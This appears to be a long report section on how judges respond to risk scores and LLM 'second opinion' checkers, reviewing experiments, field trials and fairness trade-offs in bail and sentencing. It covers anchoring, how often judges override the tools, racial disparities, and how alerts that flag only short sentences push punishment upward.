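A judge who has written down 39 months may feel bound to defend it, even against a correct alert. People in the Florida experiment changed their minds less often than they should have. They disagreed with the program in 28.3% of their first predictions. They switched to its answer in fewer than a quarter of those cases, although the published accuracy figures imply that it was right in almost two-thirds of them.

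But nobody in that experiment saw the advice first, so it cannot show that deciding first made people stubborn. A newer experiment by Noti and Chen suggests another explanation. They had 1,096 people estimate the risk posed by 50 defendants each, and everyone made a first prediction alone. One group then saw the tool's prediction every time, and adopted it in only 31% of the cases where it differed from their own. Another group saw the tool's prediction in about a third of cases, chosen at random, and adopted it 68% of the time. Both groups predicted first, so that alone cannot explain why one was much less willing to change.

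Noti and Chen suspect that people get used to constant advice and treat scarce advice as more valuable. Giving scarce advice more weight would be useful if it were better, but in their study it appeared at random, and the group that received it made slightly worse final predictions than the group that always had advice. Deviation alerts are rare by design, so a judge who sees one a month may take it more seriously than its accuracy warrants.

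Judges probably also find it easier to abandon a provisional figure they recorded privately than one they announced in court or one a court manager can read. Dominguez Braswell's proposal to protect a judge's first instincts like private notes would therefore make judges more willing to change their minds, as well as protecting their independence.

### Taking less care the first time

Judges might also put less effort into a provisional decision if they know that software will check it. A busy judge could enter a rough number and wait to see whether the software flags it. Recording a decision first would then offer little protection against automation bias, because the judge would not have weighed the evidence before seeing the software's output.

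People in Green and Chen's decide-first group made better first predictions than people with no tool, which is some evidence that they did not relax because they expected help. But participants earned a bonus for accuracy and finished in one sitting, whereas a judge may use a checker for years. A court could check for this problem by switching the checker off for a random sample of cases, without telling judges which ones until they had finished, and testing whether their provisional decisions contained more mistakes than in the years before the checker was introduced.

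Repeated advice can also make the first judgment less independent. The tool in Noti and Chen's experiment never gave any defendant a risk of zero. People with no advice predicted zero 10.5% of the time, and these predictions were more accurate than their predictions in general. People who always saw the tool's figure almost stopped predicting zero, even though they made their first predictions before seeing it. They had learned to imitate the tool, including in cases where their own approach was better.

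The same could happen to the burglary judge. After a year of alerts about long sentences, the judge might enter 30 months instead of the 39 they would have given before, and the checker would have nothing to flag. The judge's decisions would match the checker's results more and more often, and each match would look like independent confirmation. Hiding the checker's result for the current case cannot prevent this, because the judge has already seen its results for hundreds of others.

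### Reading silence as approval

A judge who gets no alert may take that as a sign that the ruling is right. In the Florida experiment, people whose first prediction matched the program's were afterward about one point more confident on a seven-point scale than people whose first prediction differed. This gap may be partly because people and programs agree more often on easy cases. Even so, the accuracy figures imply that both were wrong in about 30% of the cases where they agreed.

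The absence of a flag can be informative if the checker is good. In the earlier example of 10,000 rulings, 5% were wrong overall, but only 100 of the 8,650 unflagged rulings were wrong, or about 1.2%. A judge could reasonably find that reassuring, but not about matters the checker never examined, such as whether a witness lied. A checker could reduce this confusion by listing what it tested. A message such as "Sentence within the legal maximum, plea credit mentioned, witness evidence not assessed" would be more useful to the burglary judge than a green tick.

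### Hiding the judge's answer from the checker

Two opinions are independent only if neither influences the other, so an LLM checker needs to be protected from the judge's influence, just as the judge needs to be protected from the LLM's. *Who Makes the Decision?* (2026), a study of LLMs that monitor cryptocurrency transactions, cites evidence that numbers in a prompt anchor LLMs' answers, and that neither instructions to ignore the number nor step-by-step reasoning removes the effect. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) likewise concludes that earlier scores compromise an LLM evaluator's independence. An LLM that sees "39 months" in the judge's draft may therefore find that figure reasonable.

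The remedy in that study was to change the order of steps instead of the wording of the prompt. A court could do the same by withholding the judge's ruling from the LLM and using ordinary software to compare the two decisions. This works only for checks in which the LLM decides the case afresh. A system that looks for contradictions or missing reasons has to process the judge's draft, though the court could still remove any criminal sentence or award that the check does not need.

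### Showing advice less often

If people often make good answers worse after seeing advice, a system could withhold advice when they are likely to be right already. Noti and Chen built such a system by training a second model on 6,250 earlier predictions to estimate when the tool's figure would be more accurate than the person's. This model used the person's first prediction as an input, so the person had to make a provisional decision first. The system showed the advice in 37% of cases, and it chose correctly whether to show it 74% of the time.

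People with this selective advice scored 0.781, against 0.770 for people who always saw the advice and 0.719 for people who never did. Another group saw advice only when it was more accurate than their own prediction, which the researchers could arrange because they knew the outcomes. A court would not know them in advance. That group scored 0.825, better than the tool alone, which shows that people were more accurate than the tool in some cases and less accurate in others.

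When a predicted risk above 30% counted as high, selective advice cut the share of harmless defendants rated high-risk from 38% to 23%, but raised the share of risky defendants rated low-risk from 42% to 51%. A court would have to decide whether it preferred that balance. The method also needs known outcomes for training, which exist for many bail decisions but have no equivalent for a burglary sentence.

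Another option is to let the judge decide when to consult the machine. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (Lehner and Yeo, 2025) simulates this for doctors who look for cancer in medical images. The simulated doctor examines every image alone, keeps any answer she is confident in, and looks at the AI's recommendation and explanation only when she is unsure. In the simulation, this improved diagnoses and also served the interests of the hospital, which risks blame for mistakes a doctor would not have made without the AI.

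The numbers in the simulation are illustrative and do not come from courts. Lehner and Yeo also assumed that each such mistake would cost the hospital half as much as in most of their other simulations, because a doctor who had only sought a second opinion would be easier to defend. Part of the good result comes from that assumption. They warn that this approach increases the doctor's workload, but the extra work matters less in court, where the judge has to decide every case anyway.

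A more serious problem is that judges would have to know when they need help. In Green and Chen's experiment, people's confidence in their decisions was generally unrelated to their accuracy, and in the loans task the more confident members of the decide-first group did worse. A judge who is sure of 39 months won't consult the checker, even if the figure is wrong. Letting judges choose when to consult it therefore suits questions of discretion, where they may welcome another view. A sentence above the legal maximum should trigger an alert even if the judge has no doubts.

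### Reasons without a verdict

Some of the systems described earlier, including Insight, point out problems without recommending an outcome. The judge then has no figure to move toward.

Most experiments on explanations have instead attached them to a recommendation, often with poor results. Explanations did not improve accuracy in Green and Chen's experiment. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Lin et al., 2026) cites research in which adding an explanation made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. In Lehner and Yeo's simulations, an explanation also sometimes leads the doctor to accept a wrong answer that she would have avoided alone.

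Material that people can check seems to help more. *Is That Clear?* (2026) describes findings that sources can help people reject an LLM's incorrect answers, and that questions designed to make people reason can help them spot flawed claims. Sources and questions both suit a checker that points to page 12 of the file and leaves the conclusion to the judge. They would help less with a deviation alert, because the judge cannot check it against the file.

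### Stating the error rate

One simple way to try to prevent blind trust is to tell judges how often the checker is wrong. Wisconsin's Supreme Court has required warnings of this kind for COMPAS, a commercial risk score. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues suggest that their participants may have changed so few predictions partly because they were told the program was 68% accurate. But all participants were told the rate, so the study could not measure its effect. Participants who ignored the program because of the rate would also have ignored its correct advice.

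A single rate also hides differences between kinds of advice. Three-quarters of that program's mistakes were failures to predict a new crime, yet participants were slightly more willing to switch when it predicted no new crime than when it predicted one. For a checker, the most useful figure is the share of each type of flag that turns out to be correct. The invented checker from earlier is accurate in 89.5% of rulings but right in 30% of its flags, and a judge would respond very differently to those two figures.

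The system could instead show how uncertain it is about each case. In the meal experiment, some people saw a confidence percentage whenever the AI was unsure, and they did no better than those who saw only the explanation. *Is That Clear?* cites more encouraging evidence that people rely less on an LLM's answers when those answers include first-person expressions of uncertainty, such as "I'm not sure". This would help a court only if the model expressed doubt mainly when it was wrong.

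### Reasons for changing as well as for keeping

If judges must give written reasons only when they reject an alert, accepting it saves them time. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues tested a cruder incentive by paying some participants for correct predictions and others for following the program's advice. Participants paid for accuracy did not become more responsive to the advice, but those paid to follow it did.

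A court could balance the burden by requiring a line or two of written reasons whether or not the judge changes the decision. The burglary judge who cuts the term to 24 months would have to name the fact or rule that justified the change. An overlooked guilty plea would be a good reason, but the system's recommendation alone would not. A judge who could find no other reason might notice that the evidence still supported 39 months. The written reasons would also let an appeal court see why the sentence changed, if it had access to them.

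Agudo and colleagues would go further and have another person or a committee settle disagreements. They favor using AI for a second opinion after a human has decided, but their results made them doubt that the first person could judge the disagreement well. In the court with 10,000 rulings and 1,350 flags, a committee would review about 26 cases a week, roughly 18 of them false alarms. Its members would also need to form a view of the file before seeing the judge's decision and the checker's output, or they would face the same anchors as the judge.

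## Do working judges defer to machine advice?

Most field evidence on judges and machine advice concerns risk scores, which judges usually see before they decide. It therefore applies only indirectly to second opinions, which judges receive after recording a provisional decision that they can defend or abandon. But the field studies observed working judges deciding real cases, unlike the laboratory experiments on the order of advice.

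### The Dane County trial

Soon after an arrest in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge either releases the defendant on a signature bond, which is a promise to return to court, or requires cash bail. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, researchers tested whether these decisions changed when the judge could see the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). The PSA uses criminal history and age to rate the risk that a defendant will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A separate formula combines these ratings with local policy and recommends a signature bond or cash bail.

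In the county's experiment, described in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), a clerk numbered the cases in order of arrival. The judge received a printout of the scores and the recommendation only in even-numbered cases. Prosecutors did not know which number came next, so they could not steer a case into either group. In both groups, the judge had a police officer's account of the arrest and sometimes heard from the defense lawyer about the defendant's job and family.

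Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analyzed 1,891 cases, about 40% of the trial. Judges who saw the recommendation made the same choice in 75.5% of cases, compared with 69.9% for judges who did not see it. Seeing the recommendation therefore increased agreement by a net of about one decision in 18, and most of the agreement would have occurred without it.

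The researchers also measured two kinds of error: releasing someone who then missed court or committed a crime, and requiring cash from someone who would have behaved well without it. Neither changed significantly when judges had the score. Nobody can observe the second error in a single case, but random assignment lets the researchers estimate how much its frequency differs between the groups. Suppose each group has 100 defendants, of whom 70 would behave well on a signature bond. If judges without the score release 55 of the 70 and judges with it release 58, needless cash bail falls from 15 cases to 12. The difference would still be three if 75 defendants in each group would have behaved well, so the researchers do not need to know that number.

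The score alone was harsher than judges who did not see it. It recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while those judges required it in 25%, and following the score every time would have produced more needless bail. Llama 3, a 2024 LLM from Meta, was also harsher than the judges when the researchers gave it the facts behind the score. Whether the judges did better overall than the score depends on how bad needless bail is. For missed court dates, they clearly did better if one needless cash bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as one wrongful release. At lower values, the data were inconclusive.

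The judges therefore had good reason to resist the score, and they often did. When they saw a recommendation for cash bail, they released the defendant 48% of the time. But Ben-Michael and colleagues found no clear sign that seeing the score helped judges identify which recommendations to reject.

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports results for the whole trial. Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, judges gave signature bonds to 45% when they could see the score and 58% when they could not. Yet across the whole trial, the rate of new crime was almost the same, at 28% with the score and 27% without it. Missed court dates and days in jail before trial did not change significantly either.

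The researchers' best guess is that the PSA was poor at separating risky defendants from safe ones in Dane County, and that bail made little difference to how defendants behaved. They estimate that only about 5% would misbehave under one bail decision but not under another. If so, judges could hardly have reduced crime even by following an excellent score.

The lack of any effect on crime therefore does not show that judges ignored the score. It could even be a sign of mild automation bias. If a score of 5 was weak evidence about a defendant, judges had little reason to demand cash from another 13 in every 100 people who received that score. Griffin and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, and they report that the score caused no harm.

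### High agreement, small effect

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a larger trial of the PSA, with 9,855 cases from four Utah counties. These judges decided from paper files, without a hearing, and were much harsher than the score. The table gives rates calculated from the published results of the two trials.

| Share of cases | Dane County, score hidden | Dane County, score shown | Utah, score hidden | Utah, score shown |
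|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge and recommendation agreed | 70% | 76% | 42% | 48% |
| Cash bail when the tool recommended release | 15% | 11% | 80% | 72% |
| Cash bail when the tool did not recommend release | 43% | 52% | 85% | 84% |

Showing judges the score raised their agreement with it by about six percentage points in both Wisconsin and Utah. Comparing only the judges who saw the score would wrongly suggest that Wisconsin judges deferred to it far more than Utah judges did. Much of the agreement in Wisconsin would be expected by chance. If the judges and the tool had each chosen cash bail at their usual rates but picked the defendants independently, they would still have agreed in about 57% of cases.

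The same problem affects the figure that critics quote about RisCanvi, a tool that Catalan prisons use to estimate the risk that a prisoner will reoffend. Officials reportedly disagreed with it only 3.2% of the time, but that does not show how often it changed their assessments. It changed very few if officials working alone would have matched the tool's result in 95% of cases, but more than a quarter if they would have matched it in 70%. The low rate of disagreement is also compatible with the tool usually being right.

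People may also follow advice they do not believe. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model a decision-maker who treats a recommendation as the default and sees a downside to departing from it, such as a judge who is reluctant to overrule a high-risk assessment. Albright studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright suggests that a recommendation makes a mistake less damaging to the judge, who can share the blame for it. This might also help explain why, in Utah, nearly all the change came in cases where the tool recommended release.

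Machine advice can have such large effects in marginal cases and still have little effect overall. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* reports that judges frequently ignore these tools, which have therefore done little to reduce cash bail and detention. Many defendants are clearly safe or dangerous, and a risk assessment will not change the judge's mind about them.

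To measure automation bias, researchers need to know when the advice was wrong and what judges would have done without it:

effect of wrong advice = error rate with wrong advice − error rate on similar cases with no advice

Suppose judges working alone decide 20 of 100 cases wrongly, and judges who receive wrong advice on similar cases decide 35 wrongly. The second group agreed with the wrong advice 35 times, but the advice caused only 15 of those errors. The test suggested earlier for Insight, with planted errors that the software does not check for, would measure omission errors in a similar way. In a test of second opinions, judges in the comparison group should also reconsider their provisional decisions, because some will change their minds even without an alert.

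### Which judges override well?

A judge's decision to follow or override machine advice does not prove automation bias or good judgment. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied a risk score that Virginia introduced for sentencing in serious criminal cases. In response to the score, judges gave longer sentences to people with higher scores and shorter ones to people with lower scores. But they also systematically departed from its recommendations, and the score led to no detectable improvement in public safety or reduction in imprisonment.

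Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges tended to be more lenient than the recommendation on the basis of a defendant's age, marital status and employment, but gave longer sentences to Black defendants. Some of these choices may reflect aims other than prediction, as Stevenson and Doleac suspect, and a more accurate score would not prevent such overrides.

In an earlier version of the paper, Stevenson and Doleac also found that judges appeared to use the score less over time. This is some evidence against the fear that judges grow dependent on a tool as they get used to it. They may have learned that the score added little, or they may have gone back to old habits. In either case, judges might also come to ignore a checker that gives good advice.

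*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendations. It found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most did no better than if they had picked the cases to override at random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness.

The two groups seem to have differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. The better judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases had aggravating circumstances or who faced charges of violence against an adult. The weaker ones were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of misconduct. Angelova and colleagues also suggest that the better judges overreacted less to striking events. The evidence about these habits is only suggestive,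 because Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put the number of judges at 62, and 10% of that is about six people.

Most judges in this study would have done better if they had overridden recommendations less often, which is closer to algorithm aversion than to automation bias. But the finding concerns the recommendations they rejected and doesn't show how many wrong ones they accepted. The same judge could make both errors in different cases. More deference also wouldn't help everywhere, since in Dane County it would have led to more needless cash bail.

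### When the score is wrong

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers study wrong advice directly. Call workers there decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016, they began to see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk to the children. Some of the scores were wrong because the software had miscalculated its inputs. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later calculated what each score should have been and compared it with the one workers saw.

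The workers did use the tool. The county requires a supervisor's approval before a worker can decline to investigate certain high-scoring cases. Workers investigated 58% of such cases before the tool arrived and 71% afterward, while the overall rate stayed at about 45%. But they did not follow the tool blindly, and they apparently avoided many omission errors. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the cases in which it should have been higher, and only about 30% of the others. Among the families they visited in this range, investigators later opened a case for more than half of those whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others.

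Workers were less successful at spotting scores that were too high. Overestimated cases stood out clearly only in the highest range. When the screen wrongly indicated that closing a case required a supervisor's approval, workers still investigated 57% of the time, compared with 66% for all cases with that label. Some of those investigations may have been right, because a caller can report something alarming that the score does not include. Others may have been commission errors, or a way to avoid asking the supervisor. The same difficulty would arise if a judge could dismiss a deviation alert only after talking to a court leader.

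De-Arteaga and colleagues point to several conditions that may have helped the workers. They heard the calls themselves and could look up the correct records in another system. They had also learned the job before the score existed, and people hired later might lack that experience. Many of the scoring errors were small, so the study is weaker evidence of how workers respond to badly wrong scores. A judge who has heard the witnesses and written a provisional decision resembles the experienced call workers in some ways, unlike a judge who reads only an LLM's summary of the file.

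De-Arteaga and colleagues describe some evidence about judges from Maryland, where people made mistakes in calculating the sentences that guidelines recommended. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too high, but were more likely to follow mistakenly low ones for violent offenses, so these mistakes led to some wrong sentences. Because people made the mistakes on a worksheet, the findings show anchoring or deference to an official figure rather than faith in a machine.

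### Is there no over-reliance?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from their review that the available evidence does not suggest over-reliance and should calm fears of automation bias among lawyers. They cite the null result in Dane County, the frequent overrides and the falling influence of the Virginia score. They also write that judges who saw the PSA followed it 70% of the time, but in the trial's results, the rate was 75.5% for those judges and 70% for judges who did not see it. The correction slightly weakens the evidence that judges decide independently, but the small difference between the two groups is more important.

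Their conclusion is sound if over-reliance means handing decisions to the machine, which judges in Wisconsin, Utah and Virginia plainly did not do. It is weaker if over-reliance means automation bias, because a judge who rejects 30% of recommendations may still accept the wrong ones. The best evidence on automation bias comes from Dane County, where Ben-Michael and colleagues also analysed the cases with a cash bail recommendation separately. The results resembled those for all cases, with no clear change in how often judges released people who would have behaved well. This is some evidence against automation bias, but it covers one tool in one county and less than half of the trial.

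The many older studies provide only limited evidence. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 2019 review of 22 observational studies, which found small reductions in imprisonment and reoffending after courts adopted risk tools. More than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias. Most of the research comes from the United States, and the high-quality studies cover only a few tools. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi acknowledge these limits and call for studies that follow judges for longer.

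### From scores to written reasons

Their review leaves out LLMs, and its reassuring conclusion may not apply to them for several reasons. A risk score is calculated from a short list of facts, and a judge can easily think of something it omits. An LLM can discuss the burglar's threat to the woman in her kitchen, cite a case about threats and still recommend 24 months. A judge who would have dismissed a bare "24" because it ignored the threat can't dismiss the LLM's recommendation for that reason. The laboratory research described earlier found that explanations can make people rely more on wrong answers as well as right ones.

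Deference also depends on the task. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that researchers have mostly studied algorithm aversion in forecasting, where nobody can know the answer in advance, and have mostly found automation bias in diagnosis and fault-finding, where there is an answer to discover. Risk scores are forecasts, but a checker that looks for a missing plea reduction or a misread statute is closer to fault-finding. Judges who resisted a forecast about a defendant's behavior might therefore be more willing to accept a claim about what the law requires. That would be an advantage with a good checker, but judges might also stop looking for faults it doesn't report.

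Judges' working conditions could increase or reduce automation bias. In research that De-Arteaga and colleagues cite, complex tasks and time pressure made people rely on automation more, while accountability to others made automation bias less likely. Judges sign their rulings and can face an appeal, which should make them careful. But many have long lists of cases and little time to reconstruct an LLM's argument from the original documents.

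Rulings with invented citations show that the formal duty to check is sometimes not enough. In 2025, two US federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew error-filled rulings and later acknowledged that their staff had used AI in preparing them. An intern had used ChatGPT in one case and a law clerk Perplexity in the other. Both judges said the drafts had gone out without the usual review. The Quebec ruling that La Presse reported on in 2026 also relied on nonexistent case law.

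In each case, looking up the citations could have exposed the problem, but nobody did so in time. The errors show that checking failed, but not whether the cause was trust in the software, trust in a colleague or haste. Neals said that the intern had used ChatGPT without permission, so Neals may have trusted a draft from his own chambers without knowing where it came from. The errors also arose in first drafts rather than second opinions, and an automated second opinion that checked only citations might have caught them.

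These cases cannot show how common the problem is, because nobody knows how many rulings judges have prepared with an LLM or how many wrong suggestions they corrected before publication. The known examples are also unusually easy to find, since a lawyer who looks up an invented case will discover that it doesn't exist. If a judge gives too little weight to a truthful witness because of an LLM's advice, the ruling may cite only real cases and look normal. Checking every citation, as some new guidelines encourage, will catch invented cases but not errors in weighing testimony.

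Surveys that count how many judges use LLMs would not show whether judges defer to them. A judge might use an LLM every day to summarize transcripts and check every line, or use one only twice a year and copy the answer. Birss's remark that he does not always agree with Copilot is more informative about his habits, but like an override rate, it does not show whether he rejects the right suggestions.

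A more useful trial would give working judges the files of closed cases and have them record provisional decisions. One group would then receive a correct alert, another a wrong alert with an LLM's reasons, a third the same wrong alert without reasons, and a fourth only a request to reconsider. If more judges changed a correct ruling to a wrong one when the wrong alert came with reasons, the reasons would be responsible for the difference. Using closed cases would also remove the ethical objection to planting errors, because nobody's liberty would depend on the judges' answers. The researchers would need to choose cases with clear legal mistakes, such as a sentence above the maximum, because they could not tell which judges had been misled about whether 39 months was too long.

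## When does a second opinion make outcomes less fair?

A checker can reduce the total number of mistakes and still leave some people worse off. Suppose its alerts lead judges to correct 20 sentences but make mistakes in five others that had been right. The court makes 15 fewer mistakes overall, but if all five new mistakes affect defendants from one neighborhood, those defendants have reason to complain, especially if few of the 20 corrections went to their neighbors.

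### Copying old bias

A checker that uses past rulings as its benchmark can repeat their bias. In the burglary example, a 39-month sentence triggers an alert because it is more than two spreads, of six months each, above the predicted 24. But if judges have for years given burglars from one part of the city 30 months for the same crime, the model may learn this pattern and predict 30 months for them. A 39-month sentence would then be only 1.5 spreads above the prediction and would not trigger an alert. The same sentence for a burglar from elsewhere would still trigger one and might be shortened.

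The same checker would discourage a judge from undoing the bias. If a judge gave each man 17 months, the checker would flag only the sentence of the man from the harshly treated area as too lenient.

Leaving race or address out of the data may not help, because other details can stand in for them. *Judicial AI and the Irreparable Bias Problem* notes that anonymizing judgments can remove the facts that explain a ruling but leave clues such as a postcode, employer or school. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi add that age, which most risk tools use, correlates with race in American criminal data because Black defendants tend to be younger. Ignoring a trait can also do harm, since a tool that treats women like men will tend to overestimate women's risk of reoffending.

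A model may also work badly for people who rarely appear in its data. In Ewert v. Canada (2018), an Indigenous prisoner challenged risk tools that researchers had developed and tested mainly on non-Indigenous people. Canada's Supreme Court held that the prison service had breached its duty to use accurate information by not taking reasonable steps to check whether the tools worked for Indigenous prisoners. The court did not ban the tools.

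### Equal reliability or equal errors

Better data would not settle every complaint. In 2016, the news organization ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. The company behind COMPAS replied that its scores were equally reliable for both groups. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) analyzes the conflict between these two ideas of fairness. In the paper, a score is well calibrated if, for example, about 60% of the people it rates at 60% go on to reoffend.

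An invented example with two groups of 100 defendants shows why a score can satisfy one side and not the other. If everyone were released, 40 people in group A and 20 in group B would miss court. In both groups, 60% of the people labeled high-risk and 10% of those labeled low-risk would miss court, so each label means the same thing for everyone.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled high-risk | 60, of whom 36 would miss court | 20, of whom 12 would miss court |
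| Labeled low-risk | 40, of whom 4 would miss court | 80, of whom 8 would miss court |
| Would return to court but labeled high-risk | 24 of 60 (40%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| Would miss court but labeled low-risk | 4 of 40 (10%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |

A person in group A who would return to court is four times as likely to get the wrong label as a similar person in group B. This follows from a general relationship:

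false alarm rate = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) ÷ v] × c

Here p is the share of the group who would miss court, v is the share of high-risk labels that are correct, and c is the share of people who would miss court that the score labels high-risk. If v and c are the same for both groups, the false alarm rates must differ unless p is also the same or the score makes no mistakes.

Designers could instead equalize the error rates. Suppose the score mislabeled 20% of the people who would return and 20% of those who would not, in both groups. Then 32 of the 44 high-risk labels in group A would be correct, or 73%, but only 16 of the 32 in group B, or 50%. A judge would have to know the defendant's group to know how likely a "high-risk" label was to be correct.

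The choice matters for second opinions, such as a checker that uses the scores in the table and alerts judges when they jail someone labeled low-risk. If a judge wrongly jailed ten people from each group who would have returned to court, the checker would flag about six in group A and nine in group B. Its alerts would be equally trustworthy for both groups, but they would protect people in group A less.

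*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) shows that unequal error rates can disadvantage one group when people labeled high-risk receive stricter penalties, and treats fairness as a social and ethical question that statistics cannot answer. Green (2020), in *The False Promise of Risk Assessments*, sees the conflict between fairness measures as evidence of a deeper conflict between ideas of equality. A court can still choose sensibly between measures if it knows the checker's purpose. If that purpose is to find people who are in jail needlessly, the court should care a great deal about what share of them the checker finds in each group.

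Researchers have mostly tested the other kind of fairness. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of 11 studies that found pretrial tools generally predicted about equally well for different racial groups, although three studies found worse results for defendants of color. The review relied on whether people with the same label went on to behave in the same way, a test that a score like the one in the table would pass.

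### Equal advice, unequal responses

People may respond unevenly even to a checker that treats everyone alike. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, asked 554 online participants to estimate the chance that defendants would miss court or be arrested again before trial. Each person read short profiles of 25 defendants, which included their race. Some participants also saw a risk score. Because both groups judged the same pool of 500 defendants, the researchers could measure how far the score moved people's estimates:

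influence = (average with score − average without score) ÷ (score − average without score)

A score's influence is the fraction of the gap between people's unaided estimate and the score that closes when they see the score. If people estimate 40% without the score, the score is 50%, and people who see it estimate 47%, its influence is 0.7. The score's influence was about 0.6 for both Black and white defendants when it was lower than people's unaided estimate, but 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants when it was higher. Participants also went above the score in 30% of their predictions about Black defendants, compared with 22% for white defendants.

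The gap in influence was small in absolute terms. Higher scores raised the average estimate by 7.5 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.3 points for white defendants. This difference could be due to chance, though it was clearer when the researchers analyzed each prediction separately. The score also made predictions more accurate for both groups, closing about 59% of the accuracy gap between unaided people and the tool in each group.

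Double counting may explain part of the pattern. Participants' departures from the score were not significantly linked to race once the researchers controlled for facts such as earlier arrests and missed court dates, which were more common among the Black defendants. The score already included these facts, and participants seem to have counted them again. The burglary judge could make the same mistake by adding time for an earlier conviction when the predicted 24 months already includes eight months for it. A checker could reduce this risk by listing what its figure covers. But race was directly linked to how much higher scores influenced participants, so a list would probably not be enough.

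Kentucky judges were already receiving defendants' risk ratings when, in June 2011, a new law recommended release without cash bail for everyone rated low or moderate risk. Just before the law, about 90% of defendants had a low or moderate rating, but judges released only 32% of them without cash bail (McKay, 2025, *Who decides?*). *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) compares defendants just below the high-risk cutoff with those just above it, before and after the law. The rating changed at the cutoff in both periods, but the recommendation changed there only after the law. Judges then became substantially more lenient toward defendants just below the cutoff, and the gap in leniency between the two groups widened, which suggests that the recommendation affected their decisions.

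Judges did not extend this leniency equally. In earlier work on Kentucky, Albright found that judges overrode the recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same calculated risk. Megan Stevenson told The Intercept (2020) that judges treated "moderate risk" as low risk for white defendants and as higher risk for Black defendants. Judges could interpret the label differently because it covered scores from 6 to 13 and they did not see the exact number.

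Accounts differ on whether the law widened the racial gap overall. *Are Algorithms Increasing Bias?* describes a disparity that became visible only after the law, and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute also reports that disparities grew. But Green and Chen cite Stevenson's extensive study of the law as finding no effect on racial disparities. These findings may be compatible, since the gap between Black and white defendants with the same score is different from the gap between all Black and all white defendants.

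A recommendation can also help everyone and still create a gap. Suppose judges released 32% of both white and Black defendants before a law like Kentucky's, and 50% of white defendants and 42% of Black defendants afterward. Repealing the law would remove the eight-point gap by sending more people of both races to jail. It would be better to examine the cases in which judges rejected the lenient advice. Courts elsewhere may need to do the same. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* describes a sentencing study by Ho that found a similar racial pattern, although the advice narrowed the gap between men and women.

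Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested selective adherence more directly. In their first experiment, people received a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some believed the prediction came from an algorithm and others believed it came from a human expert. The researchers found no automation bias. In the second experiment, participants tended to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person made no significant difference.

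The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found no selective adherence. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which public authorities had relied on an algorithm that produced discriminatory results. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, training might also make them more alert. However, the effect in the second experiment may also have been less robust than it seemed.

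*‘Just like I thought’* reports an experiment in which Dutch police officers trusted and followed AI recommendations that matched their professional intuition. Explanations did not affect their trust. This habit protects people from faulty advice that an officer can recognize, but it also means that a fair system may do little to correct an officer's prejudice. An alert about a finished ruling always contradicts the judge's decision, but it can still match the judge's wider beliefs about a group, and the judge may then accept it too easily.

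The field evidence is more reassuring. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the lack of a clear effect in Dane County held across race and gender. They also cite a review of 21 articles that found little evidence that risk tools had affected racial or ethnic groups differently, though few of the studies were of high quality. A court with a checker could look for uneven responses by comparing how often judges accept each type of alert for each group. It would need to pool results from many judges, because one judge with 27 flags a year has too few cases.

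### Alerts that run one way

A checker that flags only short sentences will make punishment harsher even if each alert looks reasonable. Suppose judges' sentences for an offense are spread evenly from 12 to 36 months, with an average of 24. The checker flags only those under 18 months, which make up a quarter of the total and average 15 months. If judges raise half of the flagged sentences to 24 months, one sentence in eight rises by an average of nine months:

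new average = 24 + (1/8 × 9) ≈ 25.1 months

No alert has raised a sentence above the old average, so a manager who reviews the changed sentences one by one may see nothing wrong. If the checker also flagged sentences above 30 months, and judges cut half of those to 24, the average would stay at 24 and there would be fewer very short and very long sentences.

The problem grows if designers retrain the model on the new sentences. Its benchmark is then 25.1 months, and if the threshold stays six months below that, the checker will flag any sentence under 19.1 months. If judges' provisional sentences stay the same and judges again raise half of the flagged ones to the benchmark, the average final sentence will reach 25.4 months in the second year and level off at about 25.5 after further rounds. But if judges adopt the first year's final sentences as their normal practice, the average will reach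 25.9 months in the second year and keep rising.

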